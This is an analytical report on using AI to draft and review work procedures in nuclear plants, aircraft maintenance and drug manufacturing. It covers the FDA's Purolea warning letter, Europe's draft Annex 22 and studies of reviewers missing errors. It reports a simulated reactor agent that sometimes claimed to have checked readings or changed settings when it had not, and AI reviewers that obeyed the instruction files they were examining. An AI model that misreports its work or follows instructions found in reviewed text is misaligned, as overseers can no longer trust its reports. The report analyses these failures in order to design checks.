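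Kim and colleagues gave the model a fixed output format and rules for how steps relate to each other. They compared the results with versions prepared by people, and a person reviewed the differences and refined the rules. Their conference abstract describes a case study that measured the errors, but it gives no figures. *Beyond Digitization*, another abstract from the laboratory, by Ulrich, Kim and colleagues, says recent work has demonstrated the "viability" of an AI pipeline for such conversions. That is encouraging, but a plant would need to know how many errors remain and whether any affect an important step.

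Conversion can introduce errors without changing a word, although it should be safer than shortening or rewriting because it is meant to preserve the procedure's meaning. For example, a paper procedure might read, "IF the main pump has tripped, THEN start the standby pump," followed by a separate step to open a cooling valve. If the model nests the valve step under the condition, the software will show that step only when the main pump has tripped. Comparing the wording of the two versions would not reveal this error.

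In *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors*, a July 2026 paper, Ulrich, Folk and colleagues describe converting three paper procedures for a microreactor test facility to digital form. They do not attribute the conversions to AI. They found that writers had to decide how steps branch, what an operator must enter and which actions the system records. Later changes to any of these can alter the job while the displayed words stay much the same, and ordinary document review may miss them.

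Their solution was a fixed PDF for reviewers and the plant's records. It needs to show changes to the logic as well as the text, or reviewers will approve something different from what operators use. The researchers also pointed out that digital systems encourage writers to reuse blocks of steps. This keeps procedures consistent, but a mistake in one block can spread to every procedure that uses it. An agent allowed to edit shared blocks could therefore cause far more damage than one that edits a single page.

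### Writing something new

An experiment by a team at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute comes closest in this research to having an AI write a procedure. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that could read documents and call functions in a reactor simulator. In one test, the agent had to deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the reactor. In another, it had to generate a new procedure parallel to an existing manual, without further training. The researchers concluded that the agent could execute commands and adapt operating parameters.

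Following the pattern of a manual is useful, but the new procedure may still be incomplete, because a new job may need a precaution that the old one didn't. A simulator is a good way to check, because researchers can run the new procedure straight away and watch how the reactor responds, within the limits of what the simulator models.

*LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025) describes a related experiment in which agents followed a written procedure to lower a simulated reactor to 90% power and raise it again. The system asked for approval before each step. Occasionally it reported that it had checked a reading or changed a setting when it had not, though it did the task when told to do it again. An editing agent with the same fault could report that it had compared a draft with the basis document without opening that document. Reviewers should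 therefore rely on the log of files the agent opened instead of the agent's own account.

AI has gone further with licensing documents. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that a tool from the company Everstar wrote a 208-page chapter of a licence application in about a day. The Department of Energy estimated that a team would normally need four to six weeks. A specialist who reviewed the chapter called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues studied a similar use of AI at Idaho National Laboratory in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026).

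These documents can contain the analysis on which procedures depend, though they are not procedures themselves. If an AI tool puts a wrong limit in the analysis and a writer copies it into a procedure, verifying the procedure against the analysis will not reveal the error, because the two agree.

### A search tool that leaves the manual alone

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2025) describes a more restrictive approach for aircraft maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO). The system helps technicians find a task in the manuals but does not write the instructions. Aircraft manuals can run to tens of thousands of pages, and Jo cites field reports that technicians spend up to 30% of their time searching them.

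The software indexes the manual by chapter headings and task titles. When a technician types a request in ordinary language, the software finds the 50 closest matches. It sends the request and the matching titles to a language model, and accepts only a list of numbers that reorders the titles. If the model returns anything else, the software keeps the original order. The technician then chooses a task and opens it in the airline's usual manual viewer.

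Jo first tested this on 49,643 artificial requests for 8,229 Boeing 737 tasks. The model that most often ranked the right task first did so 79% of the time, and it put the right task in the top five 92% of the time. An ordinary keyword search put it in the top five 73% of the time. Technicians still have to choose carefully, because that model's first result was wrong for about one request in five.

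Ten licensed technicians from a Korean airline then searched the English-language manuals for ten tasks each, once in English and once in Korean.

| | English requests | Korean requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right task in the top 5 | 88.7% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| Right task in the top 10 | 95.9% | 86.0% | 90.9% |
| Average time | 14.2 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 18.0 seconds |

The technicians estimated that their usual methods took 6.35 minutes, or 15.41 minutes when they were new to the job. Based on those estimates, the system cut the time by at least 95%. The real saving is less certain because nobody timed the usual methods, and people can easily overestimate how long a tedious search takes. The saving would probably still be large even if the estimates were twice the true times.

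The accuracy test was also easier than some real searches. Jo gave the technicians the official title of each task and asked them to put it in their own words, so they already knew which task to look for in the list. A technician who starts with a symptom, such as landing gear that won't retract, may not know which of several similar procedures is right. Some of the system's failures involved tasks from different stages of the work that had almost identical titles.

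The design prevents the most worrying errors in the invented pump edit. A model that can return only a list of numbers can't delete a hold, change a limit or combine two steps. The technician also works from the same text as everyone else, with its warnings and revision date intact.

One weak point is the task preview that technicians can read before opening the certified manual. A second AI model copies the preview text from the manual's pages. Jo measured character error rates of 1.14% for Airbus A320 manuals and 2.57% for Boeing 737 manuals. Some of these errors may be harmless, but one wrong character can change a valve number. A technician in a hurry could work from the preview, especially if the certified viewer is slow. Showing only the title, or an image of the original page, would remove this risk with little downside.

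The search also cannot correct a bad manual; it would have led the Colgan mechanics more quickly to the drawing that showed the drum backwards. It would not have stopped the Air Midwest mechanic from skipping steps, either.

### What the rules require of an AI draft

Jo argues that aviation rules prohibit tools that show technicians rewritten instructions, even if the meaning is identical. The principle is sensible for a search tool, but US rules allow more drafting than it suggests. Airlines may write their own task cards, so an airline could have an AI agent draft a card and then adopt the card through its normal process, as long as the method was acceptable to the FAA.

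At US nuclear plants, the rules on review and approval in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 apply whether a person or a model wrote the draft. An agent can therefore edit procedures under these rules if it submits its edits for approval instead of publishing them itself.

The NRC also uses an AI tool, SimplifAI, to help its staff review applications to raise a reactor's power. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, by NRC branch chief Nakanishi, describes the tool. These reviews can cover about 120 technical areas, and the agency aims to finish them in less than 12 months. Staff use SimplifAI to summarise applications and are developing ways to compare them with earlier approvals. Nakanishi says that the tool must remain an aid with a "human in the loop" and that it works best with carefully selected documents. Such selection could prevent errors like the wrong pressure for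 Farley.

Nakanishi's presentation concerns the NRC's own staff and does not set rules for plants that draft procedures with AI. It does raise the possibility that if a plant's AI tool bases an application on earlier approvals, and the NRC's tool checks it against the same approvals, both could favour familiar wording over wording that suits the plant. The NRC's human reviewers would then have to notice what is different about the plant's reactor.

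By May 2024, US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators were working on joint guidance on AI, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. A researcher quoted in the article wanted limits on what AI may control by itself and argued that people should make any decision with serious consequences. Limits on control would keep an agent from starting a pump by itself, but they might not apply to an agent that rewrites the instructions for starting one.

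Neither Appendix B nor section 43.13 requires a plant or an airline to disclose that AI wrote a draft. An organisation that later discovers a fault in its AI tool can therefore find the affected procedures only if it chose to record which ones the tool helped write.

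## The FDA's warning to a drug maker whose procedures were written by AI

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned from Purolea Cosmetics Lab that AI had written the company's procedures. Purolea, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. The inspectors visited from 28 to 30 October 2025, and the FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated 2 April, gives their findings.

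Purolea said it had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records so that it would comply with FDA rules. A specification sets out what a drug or ingredient must contain and which tests it must pass. A master production record is the approved set of instructions for making a batch. Workers make every batch from a copy of it, so any mistake in the record is copied too.

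The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first doing process validation, which means collecting evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement. In the FDA's wording, the AI agent "never told you it was required".

### What the FDA did and did not link to AI

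The letter covers much more than AI, and it would be wrong to blame AI for all of it.

| What Purolea did or failed to do | Did the FDA link it to AI? |
|---|---|
| Failed to review AI-written documents for accuracy and compliance | Yes |
| Distributed drugs without process validation | Yes, because of the company's explanation |
| Had insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading door that exposed manufacturing to the outdoors | No |
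| Released finished drugs without testing for microbes | No |
| Failed to test ingredients properly and relied on suppliers' certificates without checking them | No |
| Released batches without reviewing their records | No |
| Sold shingles and herpes products without FDA approval | No |

Quality Digest argued that the basic quality failures were the real problem and that the problems with AI followed from them. This is mostly convincing, because a company that releases drugs without testing them for microbes would probably have had poor procedures whoever wrote them.

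The FDA also did not identify a particular mistake in any of the AI-written documents or report that the drugs had injured anyone. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), called the material "completely inaccurate", but the FDA did not say this in its published findings. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often AI writes bad procedures.

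AI may still have made the company's ignorance harder to notice. A company with no written procedures almost certainly knows that something is missing, but it may think it has finished once it has a full set of professional-looking documents.

Purolea stopped making drugs and promised to stop distributing them. The FDA still judged its response to the inspection inadequate and asked how the company would verify the quality of products already on the market.

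### An error of omission

The missing process validation is an error of omission, and an unusually hard one to spot, as an invented example shows.

A company asks an AI agent for a master record for a skin cream that should contain 1% of its active ingredient and may range from 0.9 to 1.1%. The agent writes sensible steps for weighing, heating, mixing for 20 minutes, cooling and filling. But in this company's tank, 20 minutes of mixing leaves 0.7% at the top and 1.3% at the bottom. If the laboratory blends equal samples from both places and tests the blend, the result is 1.0%, even though many tubes are outside the range.

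Process validation is meant to find this. Before selling any cream, the company would make several batches, test separate samples from different parts of the tank, and discover that the cream needs longer mixing. Nuclear plants validate procedures by having a worker try out the written steps. Here, that would show only that a person can follow them.

A reviewer who reads "Mix for 20 minutes" sees nothing wrong with it. Counting steps would flag the missing hold in the pump example, but a newly written record has no older version to compare against. The validation study also has its own plan and report, so it wouldn't appear as a step in the record. The reviewer could check every sentence the agent wrote, find no errors, and never learn that the study was missing.

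The FDA cited section 211.100 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which requires written procedures designed to assure a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. The FDA treats process validation as part of meeting this requirement, as somebody trained in drug manufacturing would know. But a person or an agent searching the section for the words "process validation" wouldn't find them.

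It's not clear how far the agent was to blame. It may have left out validation when Purolea asked what the law required, or Purolea may never have asked. The second seems quite possible, because people unaware of a requirement wouldn't know to ask about it. The FDA did not publish the company's prompts, and it blacked out a few words that may have named the agent. Richardson guessed that Purolea had used an ordinary commercial tool.

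A current model is probably more likely to mention validation without being asked. But when an agent reports nothing, a company can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the agent missed it. The same problem arises when a search for a pump's cautions finds none.

BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) recommends assembling approved source documents before drafting starts, and not letting AI establish the factual or procedural basis of a document. These steps protect well against a specification based on the wrong source or a generic step that doesn't suit the factory's equipment. They work less well against omissions, because whoever assembles the sources has to know that a validation report belongs among them. A safer starting point is a list of everything the company must do before it sells a drug, written by someone who knows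 the rules and did not get the list from the agent.

### Who has to review what AI writes

US drug makers must follow rules called current good manufacturing practice, or CGMP. Section 211.22(c) requires a company's quality control unit to approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The FDA found that Purolea broke this rule by not reviewing the AI-written documents. Section 211.100 also requires the departments concerned to draft, review and approve production procedures before the quality control unit approves them.

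BioPharm International points out that the FDA did not need a special rule about AI. As at nuclear plants, the duty to review and the consequences of failing to do so are the same whether or not AI wrote the draft. Under section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as "adulterated" if the way a company made it does not conform to CGMP, so the FDA doesn't have to prove that a particular bottle is contaminated.

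The FDA Group's *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown* separates this violation from a broader instruction that applies if Purolea resumes production and uses AI for CGMP work. An "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must then review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an agent. This covers advice as well as documents, so if an agent tells an employee that a test is unnecessary, the quality unit must clear that answer before anyone acts on it. Because the representative must be human, a second AI model can't give the final clearance. The nuclear rules leave open whether it could.

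Taken literally, though, the instruction would not have caught the missing validation, because by Purolea's account the agent produced no output on the subject for anyone to clear. The FDA also told the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation if it resumes production. That advice is more useful here because an auditor starts from what the company is supposed to do and can therefore notice omissions.

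The law holds the company responsible and gives its quality unit the power to reject a document. The FDA regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer and told Purolea's owner that she was responsible for her drugs' quality regardless of any agreement with a contract facility. A software supplier's terms of service would hardly shift that responsibility either. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) notes that companies remain fully responsible for an AI tool's omissions as well as its errors.

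A company that could blame its agent for a missing test would also have less reason to employ anyone who knows which tests are necessary. Richardson suspected that Purolea already had no such person: "no one knows enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong." A signature from someone without that knowledge would not make the document any safer, even though it would satisfy a careless auditor.

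### The first letter of its kind

Reports disagree about whether this was the FDA's first warning about AI. ECA's *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter* calls it the first letter relating to AI. That is too broad, since NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* counts it as the fourth to mention AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA First AI cGMP Warning Letter*, a software vendor's article, points to a February 2025 letter to Exer Labs, which makes an AI-based medical device.

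Before this letter, the FDA had never cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI in its CGMP duties, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). Manufacturing Chemist likewise considers the letter distinct from earlier enforcement because it has a separate section on inappropriate use of AI.

No later FDA letter with a similar finding seems to have attracted notice by early December 2026. That offers little reassurance, because inspectors may not find out that AI wrote a procedure unless somebody tells them, as Purolea did. A warning letter applies existing law to one company and doesn't create a new rule, although other companies would be unwise to ignore it.

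### Europe's draft Annex 22

The FDA objected to the missing review and left companies free to draft with AI. European regulators have proposed a stricter approach that depends on the type of model and its use. In 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international group of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a new annex to the EU's manufacturing guidelines. Under the draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". (GMP, or good manufacturing practice, is the European name for similar rules.) Critical applications are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other work, companies may use language models if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

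The draft permits only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. A language model may answer the same question differently on different days. Consistency makes testing more meaningful, because a company can expect the model to behave in use as it did in the test. But a consistent model can still be wrong, for example by leaving the same cleaning step out of a record every time.

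It is also uncertain whether writing a procedure counts as a critical application. A master production record plainly affects product quality, which suggests that a language model should not draft one. But a company could argue that the draft has no direct impact until a qualified person approves it. The annex doesn't resolve this question, and deals mainly with models that predict or classify data, such as those used to accept or reject a product. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that the annex never uses the word "agent", though an agent built on a language model would fall under the same exclusion.

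The drafters may not keep the exclusion. The European Medicines Agency reported in February that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments and that industry had asked to allow language models in critical work (EMA, 2026). ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering association, asked for this on condition that companies rigorously evaluate and control the models. In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafters were considering whether to judge a model by its possible effect on patients and products instead of by its type.

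The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development* lists the questions for the experts, including whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of technical safeguards and human oversight would be enough. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for giving the Commission a final text. On 4 November, the annex was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*.

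The draft's clauses on human review could outlast its ban. Under the draft, a company that tests a model less thoroughly because a person will make the final decision must monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual task. The company must also keep records and may have to check every output.

Checking outputs one at a time can still miss a repeated error. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the Pharmaceutical Online article, describes an AI tool that classified the seriousness of manufacturing problems. It had learned from a factory making sterile products, but a client also used it at a packaging site. When familiar words such as "sterile" were missing, the tool rated the problem low or medium. Staff approved each rating because it looked plausible. They discovered the error only when a periodic review compared sites and found that one had never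 had a problem rated serious.

That comparison worked because one site differed from the others. It would not reveal a requirement missing from every procedure, such as the hold that all three pump procedures lacked.

Drapeau proposes testing whether reviewers under realistic time pressure can spot particular AI failures: an invented reference, an unsupported claim about a cause, an altered fact, or a model doing work outside its intended use. This is much better than a general course on AI risks, but all four tests concern something the model did, so none tests whether reviewers notice an omission. A company should also remove a required step from one draft and a required document from another set, to see whether the reviewer asks for them.

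## How often reviewers catch a bad edit

Purolea did not review its AI-written documents for accuracy. Open-source software projects are often little better at reviewing agent instruction files, which give coding agents project instructions, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. Like a work procedure, an instruction file is ordinary prose that its reader will follow literally. No program can test whether each sentence is true, necessary or up to date, so a reviewer has to notice a bad edit.

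*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 2,870 proposed changes to these files in 2,246 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. About 72% of the changes received no substantive review. The researchers also had three AI agents review some of the changes, and the agents found only 1.3% to 3.9% of the problems that people had raised.

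### Most changes got no real review

Yang and colleagues counted a comment as substantive if it raised at least one concern about the change, such as a wrong fact or a rule in the wrong file. "Looks good to me" or a summary of the change did not count. Two coders read nearly all the relevant comments without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and they agreed closely on which were substantive.

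| Result of the review | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effective review | 721 | 25.1% |
| Comments, but none about the instruction file | 949 | 33.1% |
| Comments about the instruction file that raised no concern | 408 | 14.2% |
| At least one concern about the instruction file | 792 | 27.6% |

The first three rows add up to 72.4%, although the paper gives 71.9%. The true share is probably higher, because the sample included only changes with at least one comment from someone other than the author (a bot's notice that it had skipped the review was enough). The paper also counted pointing out a typing error as a concern.

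In a third of cases, reviewers commented on something other than the change to the instruction file. Most of these changes came with changes to other files, usually program code, and the reviewers discussed the code. The same could happen at a plant if a procedure edit is part of a long document package about new equipment.

AI reviewers did better on this measure than the paper's title suggests. Reviewers left a substantive comment on 40% of the instruction files when only AI reviewed the change, 27% when only people did, and 67% when both did. AI reviewers seem less likely than people to skip the file altogether, but projects chose their own reviewers, so the groups may differ in other ways.

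### What the AI reviewers missed

People and AI reviewers tended to comment on different things. The table shows nine of the 16 types of concern that Yang and colleagues identified. The last column gives the best result that any of the three agents achieved on each type in their test.

| Concern | Share of people's comments | Share of AI comments | Human concerns found by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
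| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% | 27 of 648 |
| A fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% | 10 of 199 |
| The text adds nothing useful | 5.6% | 0.4% | 1 of 146 |
| A command or link does not work | 5.1% | 8.2% | 9 of 134 |
| The text contradicts another source | 4.5% | 11.6% | 8 of 111 |
| The rule should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% | 5 of 98 |
| The text is out of date | 2.8% | 0.2% | 5 of 69 |
| Spelling or layout is wrong | 2.8% | 19.0% | 2 of 76 |
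| The text refers to something invented | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0 of 38 |

The researchers checked people's concerns and removed the few that were mistaken, which left 1,962. They could reconstruct the projects for 1,912 of these, and gave each agent the whole project as it stood at the time of the review. OpenCode, running DeepSeek-v4-pro, found 75 of the concerns. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 62, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, found 25. Together the agents found 132 different concerns, or 6.9% of the 1,912.

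Yang and colleagues argue that the agents failed because most of these concerns call for judgment. Whether a rule is missing or unnecessary depends on the project's history and what its developers want, much of which is unwritten. The agents also loaded the instruction file as instructions to themselves, and in several cases obeyed the rules they were supposed to examine. In another case, a person had pointed out that a file mentioned a nonexistent folder, but OpenCode listed the folder structure as one of the file's strengths.

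The missed concerns mattered to the people who wrote the changes. Where the outcome was known, they acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one agent found.

But a lack of judgment can't explain the whole result. The agents found almost none of the spelling and layout problems that people had raised, though GPT-5.5 can certainly recognise a misspelt word. Much of the low score must come from agents raising different points or very few points. Almost a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters, while people had raised an average of about four concerns per change. Agents received no credit for valid points that people had not made. The researchers also didn't measure how many of one person's concerns a second person would raise, and that number could be low too.

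The paper describes the result as a limit of the task rather than of any one model. Running three products' built-in review commands once each can't establish that, especially as stronger models have since come out.

### Finding what is no longer there

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting it. GPT-5.5 found 71, the most of any system, and the weakest system found 30. Codex's 1.3% is far below GPT-5.5's 71%, which suggests that an AI reviewer's results depend heavily on what it has to look for and how much it writes.

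GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 50 per paper. Litvak did not check how many were justified, and a person who has to read that many comments per document may start skimming them.

Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were deletions. One, for example, removed a paper's statement that its researchers had reported all their measures.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this weakness in AI-assisted medical notes. (This is not the Fox who runs Nuclearn.) They made flawed copies of accurate consultation notes by removing, adding or altering one fact. Eight versions of an AI judge then scored the notes against the consultation transcript. Depending on the version, the judge ranked the accurate note above one with added or altered text 79–94% of the time, but above one with a missing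 fact only 50–63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The judges ran without step-by-step reasoning, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

The AI did better when it was told to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. With one such prompt, it still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the accurate ones.

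Omissions were hardest to catch when another part of the note still mentioned the missing fact. In one test, a second version of the list method caught none of the 33 notes with such an omission. The shortened pump procedure has a similar problem. It still tells the operator to wait until the water runs free of air, so a reviewer who asks whether the procedure deals with trapped air could easily conclude that it does.

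### From instruction files to work procedures

The 72% figure is weak evidence about nuclear plants or airlines, where review is compulsory. Two-thirds of the changes that Yang and colleagues studied only added text, so reviewers had no old wording to compare. Someone reviewing a procedure usually has the previous version and, if the plant has kept good records, a basis document. An AI reviewer is also less likely to follow the instructions in a pump procedure than those in a file addressed to AI agents.

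The types of concern carry over much better. People reviewing instruction files most often complained that something was missing, which is also what a reviewer should have said about the pump edit. If someone had asked whether the text was still true, Amazon's old wiki page might have been corrected before an engineer relied on it.

An AI reviewer still has to open the right documents. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers. One AI reviewer based a criticism on the number 281 in a paper's main text, but the supplementary material showed that this was a typo for 69,281. A reviewer who reads only a work procedure, without checking its supporting documents, could make a similar mistake.

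### Doctors checking AI drafts

Reviewers can miss errors in an edit even when review is compulsory. Some of the closest evidence comes from doctors who check AI-written messages to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors.

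On average, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Even so, 90% agreed the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed they were safe to use.

Four errors are too few to estimate a precise miss rate, and a doctor writing to a real patient may remember details that a simulation can't supply. A plant also has more than one person review a procedure. But the participants were qualified and were checking short messages in their own field, so the result is a good reason not to assume that a competent reviewer will notice an error.

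A larger and newer experiment had a better result. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin conditions, saw an AI's answers with its sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 cases where a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time.

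These doctors had given their own answers before they saw the AI's, which may have helped. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first made people less likely to rely too much on AI. Someone reviewing a finished draft normally hasn't formed their own answer first. A plant could change this by asking the reviewer to write down what the edit should affect before opening it.

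Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an even larger study of an online patient portal. The study found that errors and unnecessary details in AI drafts gave doctors more editing to do. This finding doesn't show how many errors doctors miss.

People have done much better in some settings. A review of research on medical dictation, *For the record*, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In the trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, heart specialists identified most of the facts an AI had invented. In both cases, many of the errors were wrong words in the text, and a doctor checking dictation often knows what the speaker meant.

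It is less clear whether people find missing text harder to notice than wrong text. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that they do, because the reader has to reconstruct the missing fact from memory. That is plausible, but Fox and colleagues report that the doctors in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They also cite a study in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words and caught 61.8% on average. Individual results ranged from 42% to 92%, so the chance of catching an omission may depend a good deal on the reviewer.

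### Why errors get through

Fluent writing probably makes errors harder to notice, because awkward sentences are often a sign that the writer didn't understand the subject. The evidence is thin, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, called the effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

There is better evidence that AI text can look complete when it isn't. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 278 sections that an AI was supposed to write with the developers' own versions. The AI fully preserved the developers' meaning in 19.4% of cases and left the section out in another 19.4%. In the remaining 61.2%, it kept the general purpose but could lose particular conditions or requirements, so a reviewer checking for a section on testing would still find one. The AI was GPT-4o-mini,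 an old and small model, so a current one should lose less.

A long run of good drafts also builds trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and the most experienced group's fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

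AI reviewers can also be too trusting. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI checked another AI's drafts and could look up facts to verify them. When the researchers told it that 3% of the drafts were wrong, although the true figure was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. This was reasonable given what it had been told, since its instructions penalized each lookup, but it would have let more errors through. In a related test, the AI caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

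The number of drafts also matters because careful checking takes time. A reviewer with twice as many drafts has half as long to look things up for each, and AI can easily add more. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response.

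Comparison views also make it hard to notice a missing edit, because they highlight only the text that changed. Suppose a plant replaces a valve and lowers its pressure limit from 60 to 40 psi (an invented example). The procedure mentions the limit in five places, and an AI agent updates four. The reviewer sees four highlighted changes, all correct. The fifth mention is not highlighted, and the software may not display it at all if it hides unchanged passages. To find it, the reviewer has to search for the old number, or start from the engineering change and list everything it affects.

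### Checklists, source links and planted errors

A checklist can help if its items are specific. A reviewer can give a definite answer to "Does the procedure still include a ten-minute hold with V-2 open?", but "Is anything missing?" gives them nothing to look for. Results from Fox and colleagues support this for AI reviewers, but also show that a checklist doesn't guarantee they will catch an omission. When an AI judge wrote its own list of about 25 items for each consultation, it ranked the accurate note above one with an omission only 65% of the time, barely better than the best judge without a list. For a procedure, the list should come from the basis document and the plant's record of commitments rather than the draft under review.

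Software can also point reviewers to possible omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested such a tool on 25 AI-written hospital summaries. On average, at least one of two doctors confirmed 5.64 of the tool's ten highest-ranked suggestions per summary, compared with 3.32 for a general AI judge. A reviewer would have to dismiss almost half of the tool's suggestions, but reading ten takes little time.

*CARE* (2026) tests whether such flags help people. Three clinicians reviewed AI summaries with and without the flags, and all three covered more of the omissions with them. Part of this gain was automatic, because any omission the software flagged counted as covered, but the clinicians also marked more omissions themselves. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because only three people took part.

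Source links have a larger measured effect, though not always a good one. Chanda and colleagues compared cases where doctors thought at least one source supported the AI's answer with cases where they thought none did.

| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the AI's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
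| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Sources helped doctors accept good advice but also made bad advice more convincing. The numbers in the second row are small, and the researchers did not assign sources at random, so the wrong answers that came with persuasive sources may have been persuasive without them. Even when a source is genuine, a reviewer has to ask whether it applies to this plant, as with the wrong containment pressure in the Idaho experiment.

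Links should also make checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's work is much easier than doing the task without the AI. A link to the exact paragraph of a basis document makes checking far easier than a link to a 300-page file does.

Labelling a draft as AI-written may improve review less than one would hope. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of programmers reviewing code with planted faults, reports that the label led them to spend more time on the code but not to scrutinize it more closely.

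Planting errors is the most direct way for an organisation to measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss. Biro and Litvak both used planted errors for measurement, so their results don't show that regular tests make reviewers better. Regular tests might help, because people who rarely see an error have little reason to keep looking. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer checked more when it was truthfully told to expect more errors, and people who know that some drafts contain planted errors may do the same.

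The planted errors should include omissions, such as a missing hold. A facility should put the errors in copies that document control cannot release, so that any the reviewer misses never reach a technician.

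## Checking one AI edit from draft to release

In the invented pump example, an AI agent asked to shorten a procedure removed a ten-minute hold with the vent open and noted "No change of intent." A competent reviewer could easily approve that edit, so a plant needs other checks before and after the review. Several of these checks would also let the edit through if the plant set them up carelessly.

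### Before a reviewer sees the draft

The plant can start by limiting what the agent may change. The supervisor marks a passage, and software rejects any draft that changes the approved text outside that passage. This protects the rest of the procedure from damage that models can cause when they write out a whole file. The hold is protected only if it is outside the marked passage. The agent can merge steps 1 and 2 without affecting the hold if the supervisor marks only those steps, but it can delete the hold if the supervisor marks all six because the whole page seems too long. The check also doesn't catch incomplete edits, such as when an agent updates a pressure limit in only four of the five places it appears.

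A program then compares the draft with the approved version. It would report the missing steps and time limit, and that the draft no longer requires anyone to record start and finish times. It would also show that the remaining actions are in their original order. If a number, unit or caution is missing, the draft should not go further until somebody explains why.

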